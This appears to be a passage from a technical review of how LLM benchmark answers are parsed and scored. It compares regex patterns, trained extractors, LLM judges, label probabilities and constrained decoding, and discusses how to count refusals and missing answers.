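| Model | Format required, patterns | Format required, xFinder | Reasoning, patterns | Reasoning, xFinder |
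|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 72.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 66.8 | 70.6 | 71.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.1 | 43.3 | 37.7 | 43.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 44.9 |

Reasoning lowers Llama-2-7B's measured accuracy by more than five points when the patterns extract the answers, but makes almost no difference when xFinder does. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-1B show the same contrast. Most of the loss in these three models comes from the parser, but someone who used only the patterns would attribute it to reasoning.

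Reasoning helped the stronger models by 3 to 5 points with either parser. The benefit of free text was larger in science and mathematics than in the humanities, where recalling a fact is often enough. But longer answers improved accuracy only slightly. Molfese and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU-Redux was only 0.6 points higher with 1,000 characters before the answer than with about 100.

### Larger models

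Molfese and colleagues had no budget for models above 8 billion parameters and expected larger ones to behave similarly. A later study partly supports this. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues tested 36 open models with up to 70 billion parameters on 15 tasks. In every prompt, they told the model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. On the multiple-choice tasks, pattern matching correctly marked 88.8% of responses as right or wrong.

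The researchers separated responses in which the pattern found no answer from those in which it found one but the comparison with the correct option went wrong. The table shows how far pattern matching moved each model's multiple-choice accuracy, in points, and its average rank among the 36:

| Model | Change in accuracy | From finding no answer | From the comparison | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
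| Qwen-3 0.6B | −20.8 | 0.0 | −20.8 | down 2.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | up 3.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | −23.3 | −0.9 | −22.3 | down 6.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | up 1.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | up 4.7 |

Larger models don't reliably lose less accuracy, since Qwen-3 32B loses far more than Qwen-3 4B. High coverage doesn't reliably prevent losses either. The pattern found an answer in nearly all of Qwen-3 32B's responses, but the model still lost almost 24 points. The loss equals $am-(1-a)w$, which can never exceed $m$, so $m$ for this model must be at least as large as this loss.

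The reference verdicts came from another language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human labels. Errors at that rate could account for only a point or two of the 24.

In these results, using a model only as a fallback fixed few of the pattern's errors. The researchers trained a small classifier to judge whether a response is correct, and it was right on 97.7% of multiple-choice responses. The pattern alone was right on 88.8%. Using the classifier only where the pattern found nothing raised this to just 90.5%, because most of the errors were in responses that the pattern had already matched.

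The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) contains a real reversal like the one in the worked example. On MMLU, Gemma-3-27B scores higher than Qwen-3-32B when answers are graded by pattern matching, but lower when people read them. The report attributes such pattern-matching errors to formatting that differs from model to model, such as bold type, italics and boxes around the answer.

### Extractors trained for the job

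To build xFinder, Yu and colleagues collected responses from more than ten models and labelled the answer in each. GPT-4 labelled the 26,900 training examples twice, and people settled the label wherever its two labels differed and for every mathematics question. The researchers then trained 19 small models to take a question, a response and the permitted answers, and return one of those answers or "No valid answer".

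They tested the extractors on 4,482 responses to new tasks and report two measures. Extraction accuracy is the share of responses from which the parser returns the same answer as a human. Judgment accuracy is the share for which it reaches the right verdict, correct or incorrect. The table compares xFinder with LM Eval Harness, the package that Biderman and colleagues maintain, in percent:

| | Letter options: extraction | Letter options: judgment | Category names: extraction | Category names: judgment |
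|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Eval Harness | 65.9 | 81.2 | 83.8 | 97.5 |
| xFinder-Qwen | 94.8 | 97.8 | 92.8 | 96.3 |
| xFinder-Llama | 95.5 | 97.5 | 95.4 | 97.3 |

On ordinary classification tasks, where the answers are category names such as "positive", the patterns misread 16% of responses but gave the wrong verdict on only 2.5%, slightly fewer than xFinder. Most of the misread responses were probably wrong or invalid anyway, so misreading them did not change the score. Yu and colleagues treat a gap between these two error rates as a sign of unreliability. It can be one, because the same parser would distort the score more for a model that got more of those items right. But someone who needs only an accuracy figure for a sentiment test would have gained nothing from using xFinder here.

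On letter options, xFinder was clearly more accurate than OpenCompass, the best pattern-matching framework, extracting 94.8% of answers correctly against 77.5%. The paper's headline figures, 93.4% and 74.4%, overstate the difference somewhat because xFinder's covers all four question types, while OpenCompass's covers only letter and mathematics questions. The models under test were mostly small ones from 2024 or earlier.

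A single extraction rule that does not suit a model's style can cause large differences between frameworks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2% with the extraction patterns from three frameworks, and 80.2% with xFinder.

### How model-based extractors fail

Molfese and colleagues found that xFinder's results differed from human readers' mainly when it returned an option for a response the readers had marked as invalid. Some of those responses gave reasons for one option and then named another. One included an explanation that most Venus figurines come from Europe but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". Others listed several options as correct, one after another.

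To test these weaknesses, the researchers used Gemini-1.5-Flash to produce 1,000 contradictory responses and 1,000 responses with several answers, then checked them by hand. xFinder-Llama marked only 1.9% of the contradictory responses and 10.9% of those with several answers as invalid. For xFinder-Qwen, the figures were 0.6% and 0.9%.

Every response in the set was faulty by design, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary use. In the hand-read sample, only 23 of 1,000 responses contained conflicting answers. Evaluators could also disagree about whether returning "Africa" is a mistake. Those who want the model's stated conclusion would accept it, while those who want consistent answers would reject it. Returning one option from a response that endorses all four is harder to defend.

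An extractor can also answer the question itself instead of extracting an answer from the text. The researchers wrote texts that list every option and state that one is correct without indicating which, so the right output is "No valid answer". In one version of the test on MMLU-Redux, xFinder-Llama chose an option for 58.9% of these texts, and 68.2% of those choices were correct, so about 40% of texts with no answer would have earned credit. The same calculation gives 56% on ARC.

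The smaller xFinder-Qwen chose an option for as many as 96.9% of the texts in another version, but only 23.1% of its choices were correct, about the rate expected from guessing. A more knowledgeable extractor can therefore distort a score more when it doesn't follow its instructions, because it replaces missing answers with correct ones, which raises $w$ in the formula. The effect on real scores should be small when nearly every response contains an answer and larger when many do not, as when long reasoning hits a token limit.

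Larger extractors made few errors in recent checks. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to extract answers and measured its accuracy against human readers at 95% to 99%, depending on the task. The paper corrects for the remaining errors with prediction-powered inference, which uses a hand-checked sample to estimate the parser's bias and remove it from the overall result.

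*LogicSkills* (2026) reports 98% to 99% accuracy for its extractor model, based on 100 responses. GPT-4o reviewed all 100 and flagged five, and a person then read those five and ten of the others. The one clear error occurred when a response changed part of its answer midway and the extractor missed the change. Only GPT-4o checked the other 85 responses, so any extraction error it missed there would have gone undetected.

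### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length before they answer produce far more text that a parser can misread. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested five open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, using five extraction rules. The ranking of the three Qwen3 models changed with the rule. The 8-billion-parameter model came first under a strict rule that accepts only phrases such as "The answer is", but last under a broader rule that also accepts phrases such as "should be the answer", which put the 14-billion-parameter model first.

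The differences were larger on MMLU-Pro (accuracy in %):

| Extraction method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict phrase | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Last letter in brackets | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| Format requested in the prompt | 52.6 | 59.5 | 45.8 |
| Broader set of phrases | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| Last single capital letter | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 |
| The software's own rule for MMLU-Pro | 72.1 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
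| Answer regeneration | 77.0 | 72.6 | 72.0 |

Some of the low scores occur because several of the rules, as published for MMLU, match only the letters A to D, while MMLU-Pro questions can have up to ten options. These rules give no credit for a correct answer of E or later, however clearly the model states it. The prompt for the row with the requested format also contains an extra instruction, which may have changed the models' responses.

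Phrase rules can also fail when a response includes reasoning. If a question asks which statement is *not* correct, a rule that looks for "correct" may return an option the model discussed and ruled out. Where the parser looks can matter as much as the phrase it looks for. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, describes a task whose parser reads only the last line, so it ignores correct items that a model names in its reasoning but leaves out of that line.

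Jo and colleagues propose answer regeneration as a remedy. After the model responds, the evaluator sends it the original prompt and that response, followed by "Answer:". The model then gives a short answer with its reasoning mode turned off. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can take the letter with the highest probability. Answer regeneration raised MMLU accuracy by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best of the five rules for each model, but it requires an additional model call for every item.

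The gain seems to come both from reading the first response better and from answering the question again. The researchers read 300 responses for which regeneration and the rules gave different answers, and the regenerated answer matched the human reading far more often. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 86.3% when given Qwen3-32B's responses, close to the 87.1% that Qwen3-32B achieved by regenerating its own answers. A model that small probably could not have answered so many questions without relying on the reasoning in those responses.

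A stronger model that regenerates another model's answers can add its own knowledge. DeepSeek's R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it regenerated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B regenerated them. Across the five models, between 2.8% and 6.8% of responses ended before the reasoning was complete, and regeneration produces an answer even when the original text contains none. Jo and colleagues recommend using the model under test for both steps, so that any added knowledge comes from that model.

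They also point out that regeneration ranks the Qwen3 models in order of size. This ordering makes the result plausible, but using it as evidence assumes that the largest model is the best, which is part of what the test is meant to measure.

### Korean answers

Parsing failures can also lower scores more in one language than in another. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of existing tests, and compares 15 open models in English and Korean. The prompts included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command. The parser found no answer in 13.33% of Gemma-3-4B's English responses and 97.99% of its Korean ones. Since these responses counted as wrong, the model's Korean score could be at most about 2%, however many of its answers were correct.

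The researchers then added rules for common Korean phrases, such as "정답은 B 입니다" ("the correct answer is B"), and scored the saved responses again. They report that the failure rate fell to 1.14% for Gemma-3-4B and from 66.77% to 14.81% for OLMo-3-7B. However, another table in the paper shows that 43.40% of Gemma's Korean responses contained neither a box nor a phrase the new rules could read. The 1.14% and 43.40% figures cannot both describe the same final parser, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

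The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the old order and the new. With 15 models, that is roughly equivalent to one model moving up two places while the rest keep their order. The old parser had missed few answers from most models, so repairing it could change one score dramatically and still leave the ranking almost intact. The researchers also read 160 of the remaining failures and found a valid answer in only two. The others contained irrelevant explanations, repeated the options or gave no answer.

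### Judges that see the correct answer

Instead of extracting the answer, an evaluator can give the response to an LLM judge, a language model that sees the correct answer and decides whether the response matches it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues reported in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (October 2026) that this can go badly wrong even on multiple-choice questions. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in six languages. The judge, M-Prometheus-14B, scored each response from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as correct.

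On a translated version of MMLU, the judge marked 66.0% of a sample of responses as correct, while human reviewers accepted only 37.9%. The judge accepted about 47% of the answers that the reviewers considered wrong. With these figures, the accuracy formula gives an $m$ of about 3.5%, so the judge rarely rejected a right answer, and nearly all of its errors raised the models' measured accuracy.

Such a judge also makes differences in accuracy look smaller. If $m$ and $w$ are the same in two languages, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-m-w$, here about 0.49. When Yeom and colleagues compared the chosen letter with the correct letter, accuracy was 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones. The formula predicts a gap of about 10 points under the judge, but the measured gap was 3.8. The judge therefore probably credited wrong answers more often for Hindi questions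 than for English ones, although the error rates come from only about 300 responses across all the languages.

Matching the letter worked much better. It agreed with the reviewers' verdict on the chosen option for 98.1% of responses. It agreed with their overall verdict for only 85.6%, mainly because the reviewers also rejected responses that gave the right letter with a wrong explanation. The researchers therefore used letter matching for this test and kept the judge for two others with free-text answers. On those two tests, the judge made the opposite error, and its acceptance rates were 5.7 and 7.7 percentage points lower than the reviewers'.

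The choice of judge can matter even more. Jo and colleagues had several models grade the same Qwen3-32B responses to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers. The score was 3.1% when Qwen3-32B judged its own responses and 93.9% when R1-Llama-8B judged them. A hand check of 100 responses showed that Qwen3-32B rejected both right and wrong answers, while R1-Llama-8B tended to accept both. When a judge gives almost every response the same verdict, $1-m-w$ is close to zero, so the correction formula cannot recover the true accuracy from its scores.

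## Can an evaluator avoid parsing free text?

An evaluator can avoid most parsing by reading the probabilities of the option labels or by restricting what the model can write. Both methods prevent many misreadings, but they can record a category when the model would have refused, hedged or chosen something else.

### An answer at any probability

Label-probability scoring returns the option label with the highest probability, however low that probability is. The table gives invented probabilities for the token after "Answer:" in two models.

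| Next token | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 0.0066 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.9901 |

The method records A for both models. Model 1 would almost always begin its response with a letter, but Model 2 would do so about once in a hundred responses and otherwise begin with something like "Sure" or "I".

Evaluators often divide the winning label's probability by the total for all the labels. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliable models' answers are, defines both the raw and the normalized figure:

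$$\hat{p}_{\text{raw}} = P(\ell^*), \qquad \hat{p}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{P(\ell^*)}{\sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell)}$$

Here $\ell^*$ is the winning label and $L$ is the set of labels. The total for the four labels is 0.99 for Model 1 and 0.0099 for Model 2, but this difference is lost in the normalized figure, which is 0.67 for both.

The recorded answer can still be right when the total is low. For example, Model 2 might go on to write "Sure! The answer is A." To find out how often the two methods agree, an evaluator has to compare the label probabilities with what the models write.

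### The first token and the written answer

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable answer label with the written answer for six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used MMLU and 414 opinion survey questions, and trained a classifier to find the chosen option in each written response. On the survey questions, the label and the written answer differed in up to 66.2% of cases.

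*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, added Gemma-7B. The table shows both papers' MMLU results, in percent, for prompts that asked for only a single letter.

| Model | Label and written answer differ | Accuracy from labels | Accuracy from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
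| Llama-2-70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

Llama-2-7B's two answers differ on half the questions, but its accuracy changes by only 6 points. Either both answers are wrong on many of those questions, or the gains and losses mostly cancel out. The follow-up reports a slightly higher accuracy from text for this model, 43.1%.

The position of the letter may explain part of Gemma's 20-point gap. The model usually repeated "Answer:" before giving the letter, so the letter was not the first token. But when the researchers read the label probabilities at the third token instead, the resulting answers were only slightly more consistent, and still less consistent than the written answers.

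In most models, stricter instructions reduced the disagreement between the most probable label and the written answer but did not remove it. Including an example of the answer format could increase it. When the prompt contained a dummy question with "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B's most probable label was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt instructed it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the labels.

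Text-based and label-probability scores differed most when a model refused to answer. Llama-2-7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it scored zero there when Wang, Ma and colleagues read its text. Label-probability scoring still recorded an option for each question, and some of those options were correct. An evaluator measuring the model's knowledge may prefer the second result, but a user of the chatbot would have received no answer.

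These models date from 2023 and early 2024. Molfese and colleagues' later comparison with human readers, described in the previous section, covered eight small open models. Its kappa values imply that label probabilities differed from the human reading on about 4% of responses when the prompt required a format and about 19% when it did not, assuming the four letters are about equally common. The method therefore works much better with models and prompts that reliably put the label first. Neither check covers the leading commercial models of 2026.

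### The space before the letter

An evaluator who reads label probabilities has to choose between the bare letter and the letter with a space before it, because the two are often different tokens. The evaluator compares the letters with a space attached if the prompt ends with "Answer:", and the bare letters if the prompt already includes a space after "Answer:". Published studies and software packages use both methods.

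Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two conventions on 15 open models. On MMLU, every model scored higher when the space belonged to the letter's token, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. The following results are in percent:

| Model | Bare letter | Space and letter together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.8 | 74.6 |
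| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3 | 82.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9 | 83.2 |

The choice changes which model comes first, although the top two are less than a point apart under either convention. The largest difference in the study, just over 11%, was for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text. On MMLU, no model gained more than about 2.5 points.

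The likely explanation is that a tokenizer normally splits "Answer: D" into "Answer", ":" and a single token for the space and the letter. A prompt that already ends in a space puts the space and the letter in separate tokens, which is rare in the training text. Results with digits support this explanation. Llama 3.1's tokenizer always separates a digit from the space before it, so the evaluator reads the same token under both conventions, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.2% with either.

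Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend treating the space and the letter as one token and comparing models only under that convention. This convention also brought the models' probabilities closer to their actual accuracy. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 7.4 to 1.7 points. The recommendation is easy to follow, but it addresses only one source of variation. Listing the options before the question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 17 points with the bare letter and 16 with the space attached.

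### Reasoning and hidden probabilities

Label probabilities read straight after the prompt leave out any reasoning. To include it, an evaluator has to read them after the model has reasoned, as in the answer regeneration that Jo and colleagues proposed. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step, accuracy rose to about 70% and the choice of space no longer made a significant difference. But the evaluator then has to generate the full response and decide where the reasoning ends, which removes much of the method's simplicity.

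Some companies withhold token probabilities entirely, and others reveal only some of them. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a test that asks models to identify the morals of fables, OpenAI's API gave probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o, though these consistently included the option labels. The researchers could not get probabilities for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5, o3-mini or DeepSeek R1.

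### Three ways to require a format

If the evaluator has to use text, restricting its form makes the label easier to find. A common choice is JSON, which stores information in named fields, such as {"label": "positive"}. Evaluators can require a format in three ways that are easy to confuse:

| Method | What happens | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt asks for a certain format | The model may ignore it |
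| Schema checked afterwards | A program compares the finished response with a formal list of fields and permitted values | The response may fail the check, so the evaluator must reject it, repair it or ask again |
| Constrained decoding | The software blocks every token that would break the format while the model is writing | The model may have to give an answer it would not have chosen |

Product names don't always show which method is in use. "JSON mode" may ensure only that the response is valid JSON. In that case {"label": "unsure"} passes, even if the prompt allows only "positive" and "negative".

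Constrained decoding works at every step of the response. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

$$P_C(s_t) = \frac{P(s_t)\,\mathbb{1}[s_t \text{ is allowed}]}{Z_t}$$

where $s_t$ is the token at step $t$, all the probabilities depend on the text so far, and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens before rescaling.

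### How blocking creates an answer

Suppose a model reads a review that only describes a film's plot, and gives "neither" a probability of 0.90, "positive" 0.06 and "negative" 0.04. If the software allows only the last two, $Z_t$ is 0.10 and the probability of "positive" rises to 0.06/0.10 = 0.60. The model then labels the review positive, and the label looks the same as a confident answer. The software also hides refusals, because it blocks the "I" of "I can't help with that".

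When each label is a single token, this procedure gives the same answer as label-probability scoring, provided the software always picks the most probable token. Longer labels introduce another problem, because the software checks one token at a time. Suppose the labels are "harmful" and "not harmful", and the model is about to write "not sure":

| Step | Probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First word | "not" 0.60, "harmful" 0.30 | "not" |
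| Word after "not" | "sure" 0.95, "harmful" 0.01 | "harmful", the only word allowed |

The output is "not harmful", which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006. The other label, "harmful", is 50 times as likely. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes this weakness and methods that try to correct it by considering the probability of the whole output. That is difficult for long outputs, but with a short list of labels the evaluator can calculate each label's probability.

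Nguyen and colleagues prove that blocking cannot lower expected accuracy if the prompt, the required format and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer is allowed. If $Y^*$ is the correct answer, its probability becomes

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. In the film example, if the dataset lists the review as positive, the chance of a correct score rises from 6% to 60%. This follows from how accuracy treats "neither", which earns nothing, while a forced choice is sometimes right. A higher score after blocking therefore need not mean that the model classifies better.

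The guarantee fails when the permitted list leaves out the right answer. *Structured outputs create false confidence*, a blog post by the software company Boundary, gives the example of a receipt-reading program that is sent a picture of an elephant. If the format has fields only for a receipt, the model has no way to report that the picture is not a receipt. Adding a category such as "cannot tell" gives it a way, but also changes the test, since the model can now choose that category for difficult items that do have a correct label.

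### Failures that remain

If an evaluator requires a format but doesn't block tokens that would break it, some responses still won't follow it. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025) tested three open models and GPT-4 on 32 datasets in eight languages. The models kept explaining their choices even when the prompt told them not to, so the researchers added Instructor, a tool for controlling the structure of the output. All four models still sometimes wrote more than the label, and some of the open models did so in as many as 10% of responses.

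The researchers counted responses that added text to the label as errors. A model that did this in 10% of its responses would therefore have lost 10 points of accuracy if all the labels in them were right. GPT-4 beat the open models on three of the four tasks, and some of its lead may come from following the format more often.

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models without constrained decoding. Verma put a schema in the prompt, checked each response against it, and sent the error message back to the model when a response didn't match. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. The failure rate ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced 878 of the failures.

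| Cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Code-block marks around the JSON | 60.5% |
| Text or list of the wrong length | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong form | 11.2% |
| A copy of the schema instead of an answer | 3.4% |
| Text before the JSON | 0.8% |
| Value outside the permitted list | 0.7% |
| Invalid JSON for another reason | 0.1% |

The most common cause of invalid responses was a row of backticks, which chat programs use to display code. The backticks don't affect whether the answer is right. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts had them and failed, so an evaluator who accepted only strictly valid first responses would have scored Haiku zero.

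Removing the marks made only 48% of the affected responses valid, because most of the others also contained text that was too long. The tasks were answering questions and extracting facts, with several fields to fill in. A classification response that contains only a label has fewer ways to fail, so removing the marks should make a larger share of those responses valid. The most relevant figure for classification is the 0.7% for values outside the permitted list, which was eight cases.

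Retrying after a failure fixes many responses but can make a comparison less fair. Haiku needed an average of 9.4 attempts to complete a three-step task that other models often finished in three. An evaluator who allows retries should at least check whether the retries also gave some models extra chances to change a wrong answer.

A model can also follow the format too literally. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) reused a mathematics prompt that told models to put their final answer in a box and showed the box with the word "ANSWER" inside. In 43.8% of 10,000 responses, Qwen3-8B copied that word instead of giving a number. A parser would find a box in each of these responses, so coverage alone would not reveal the problem.

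The researchers then added one solved example, "What is 1+1?", with the answer 2 in a box. Copying fell to 0.02%, and accuracy rose from 22.1% to 33.7%. The other five models copied the word in less than 3% of responses, but some failed in a different way. Qwen2.5-3B produced no box in 99.5% of responses to the original prompt and scored 0.1%, compared with 22.6% when the prompt included the example.

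These failures had already affected a research result. The prompt came from a study of a method that skips or repeats some of a model's layers to improve its answers. When Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the study, choosing layers for each question raised accuracy only where the original prompt had broken the answer format, and that gain disappeared once the solved example had fixed the format. A classification prompt with a placeholder such as "Answer: [label]" carries the same risk, and adding a solved example is an easy precaution.

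### Do strict formats lower accuracy?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, started the dispute by comparing free text with several required formats. On three reasoning tests, stricter formats generally led to lower scores. The table shows their percentage scores on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The last column shows the share of each model's JSON output on this test that a program could not read.

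| Model | Free text | Any JSON | JSON with set fields | Unreadable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 |

Tam and colleagues conclude that parsing errors are not the main reason for the losses. That fits GPT-3.5, which lost 27 points although nearly all its JSON was readable. It fits Claude 3 Haiku much less well, because Claude's 63-point loss is close to its share of unreadable output. Most of that loss may come from broken JSON.

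Some of the other losses came from the order of the fields. On a test of joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered without reasoning first.

On four classification tests, by contrast, JSON mode did about as well as free text or better, including on one that asks for a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases. The researchers suggest that JSON mode reduces errors by limiting the possible answers, while free text can lead to parsing errors. If so, part of JSON mode's advantage comes from how the answers are scored.

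Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, replied on behalf of .txt, a company that works on constrained decoding and so has an interest in the outcome. His main objection was that the prompts were not comparable. One JSON prompt told the model "You must use the tool" but did not describe a tool or mention JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran the three reasoning tests on Llama-3-8B:

| Test | Unconstrained | Constrained |
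|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

The reply is good evidence that poor prompts caused the largest losses. It is weaker evidence that constraints improve accuracy, because the last-letters test has only 150 questions and a four-point gain is six more correct answers.

Kurt also rescored one set of saved free-text responses from the original study. Accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used as a parser, and 61% with a few more patterns. He wrote the extra patterns after reading these responses, so they might do less well on new ones. Even so, the choice of parser changed the free-text score by more than 20 points, as large a difference as many of the disputed losses.

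Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of blocking tokens. They tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic questions with four formats, including JSON, and turned off the models' separate reasoning mode. The table shows the average change from free text in percentage points for six of the models.

| Model | Free-text accuracy | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
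|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |

For the open models, most of the loss appeared when the prompt asked for the format, and blocking tokens added a smaller loss. The newer commercial models lost nothing on average when the prompt only requested a format. GPT-5.4 nano's large drop came from enforcing formats other than JSON. The enforced figures for Claude and Grok cover only JSON.

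Part of the apparent loss in this study also came from parsing. On the mathematics questions, the extraction rules missed correct answers in unfamiliar formatting, and the measured loss shrank when the researchers used a language model to grade the answers instead. The multiple-choice science questions, which are closest to a classification test, showed a statistically significant change in only 7 of 48 comparisons, but that test has just 198 questions, so it could miss small changes.

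Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues support the same diagnosis. With the same prompt and required format, constrained decoding generally matched or beat unconstrained decoding in open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from ruling out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters when the question gave four names. Models still often did worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned in free text. The main tests covered mathematics and letter puzzles, so they provide little direct evidence about ordinary classification.

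The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Most of the evidence that a required format can lower accuracy comes from reasoning tasks and from smaller or older models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters may use much of its limited capacity to follow the format. The model may then give a wrong answer in a valid format, an error that no format check can detect.

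For such tasks, the evaluator can leave the reasoning free and restrict only the label. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer freely and then rewrite its answer in the required format. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) combines both steps in one response. The model writes freely until it produces a certain token, and the software then starts restricting the output to the required format. In the group's later experiments, this added fewer than 15 tokens. The software can also start the restriction when the reasoning reaches a set length, so a model that has not finished reasoning still has to give an answer.

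## How should a missing or unusable answer be scored?

For most accuracy scores, the best default is to count an unusable answer as wrong, because failing to answer then can't raise a model's score. An unusable answer is a response that does not give one readable category, such as a refusal or a text that stops before its conclusion. This default makes no sense when a server fault caused the failure, and it penalizes a model that correctly points out that a question has no answer. It also does not suit tests that count harmful or biased responses, where a model can score well by not answering.

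### Why is the answer missing?

At least seven different events can leave an item without a category:

| What happened | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model replies that it only helps with software | The model won't do the task, but may know the answer |
| Safety filter | The provider's software blocks the question | Something about the product, nothing about the model's knowledge |
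| Cut-off text | The reasoning reaches the token limit | The limit was too low, or the model was repeating itself |
| Several answers | "News article or presentation" | The model was undecided or corrected itself |
| Label outside the list | "Legal document", when the list has no such category | The model ignored the list, or nothing on the list fitted |
| Justified "cannot be determined" | The question is about a missing picture | The model noticed that information was missing |
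| Technical failure | The provider's server rejects the request | Nothing about the model |

A parser can't tell a refusal from a blocked request, since neither contains a category. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a test of language models used as judges, therefore records refusals flagged by the provider separately from output that the parser can't read.

A model is sometimes right not to answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked models questions about images but removed the images. The share of unreadable responses rose from 10.3% to 67.5% for GPT-5-nano and from 0% to 20.5% for InternVL3-8B, but only from 0% to 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. Ristretto-3B would look the most reliable if judged by coverage alone, even though it was answering questions about images it had not been given.

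A question can also ask for something nobody knows yet. In *norregel*, a test of amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law, Nicolaysen (2026) left out 23 questions about the rules on 14 February 2027 because the legal data dated from October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a readable value for 88% of the main questions but for none of these 23. Counting them as wrong would have penalized the model for what was probably good judgement.

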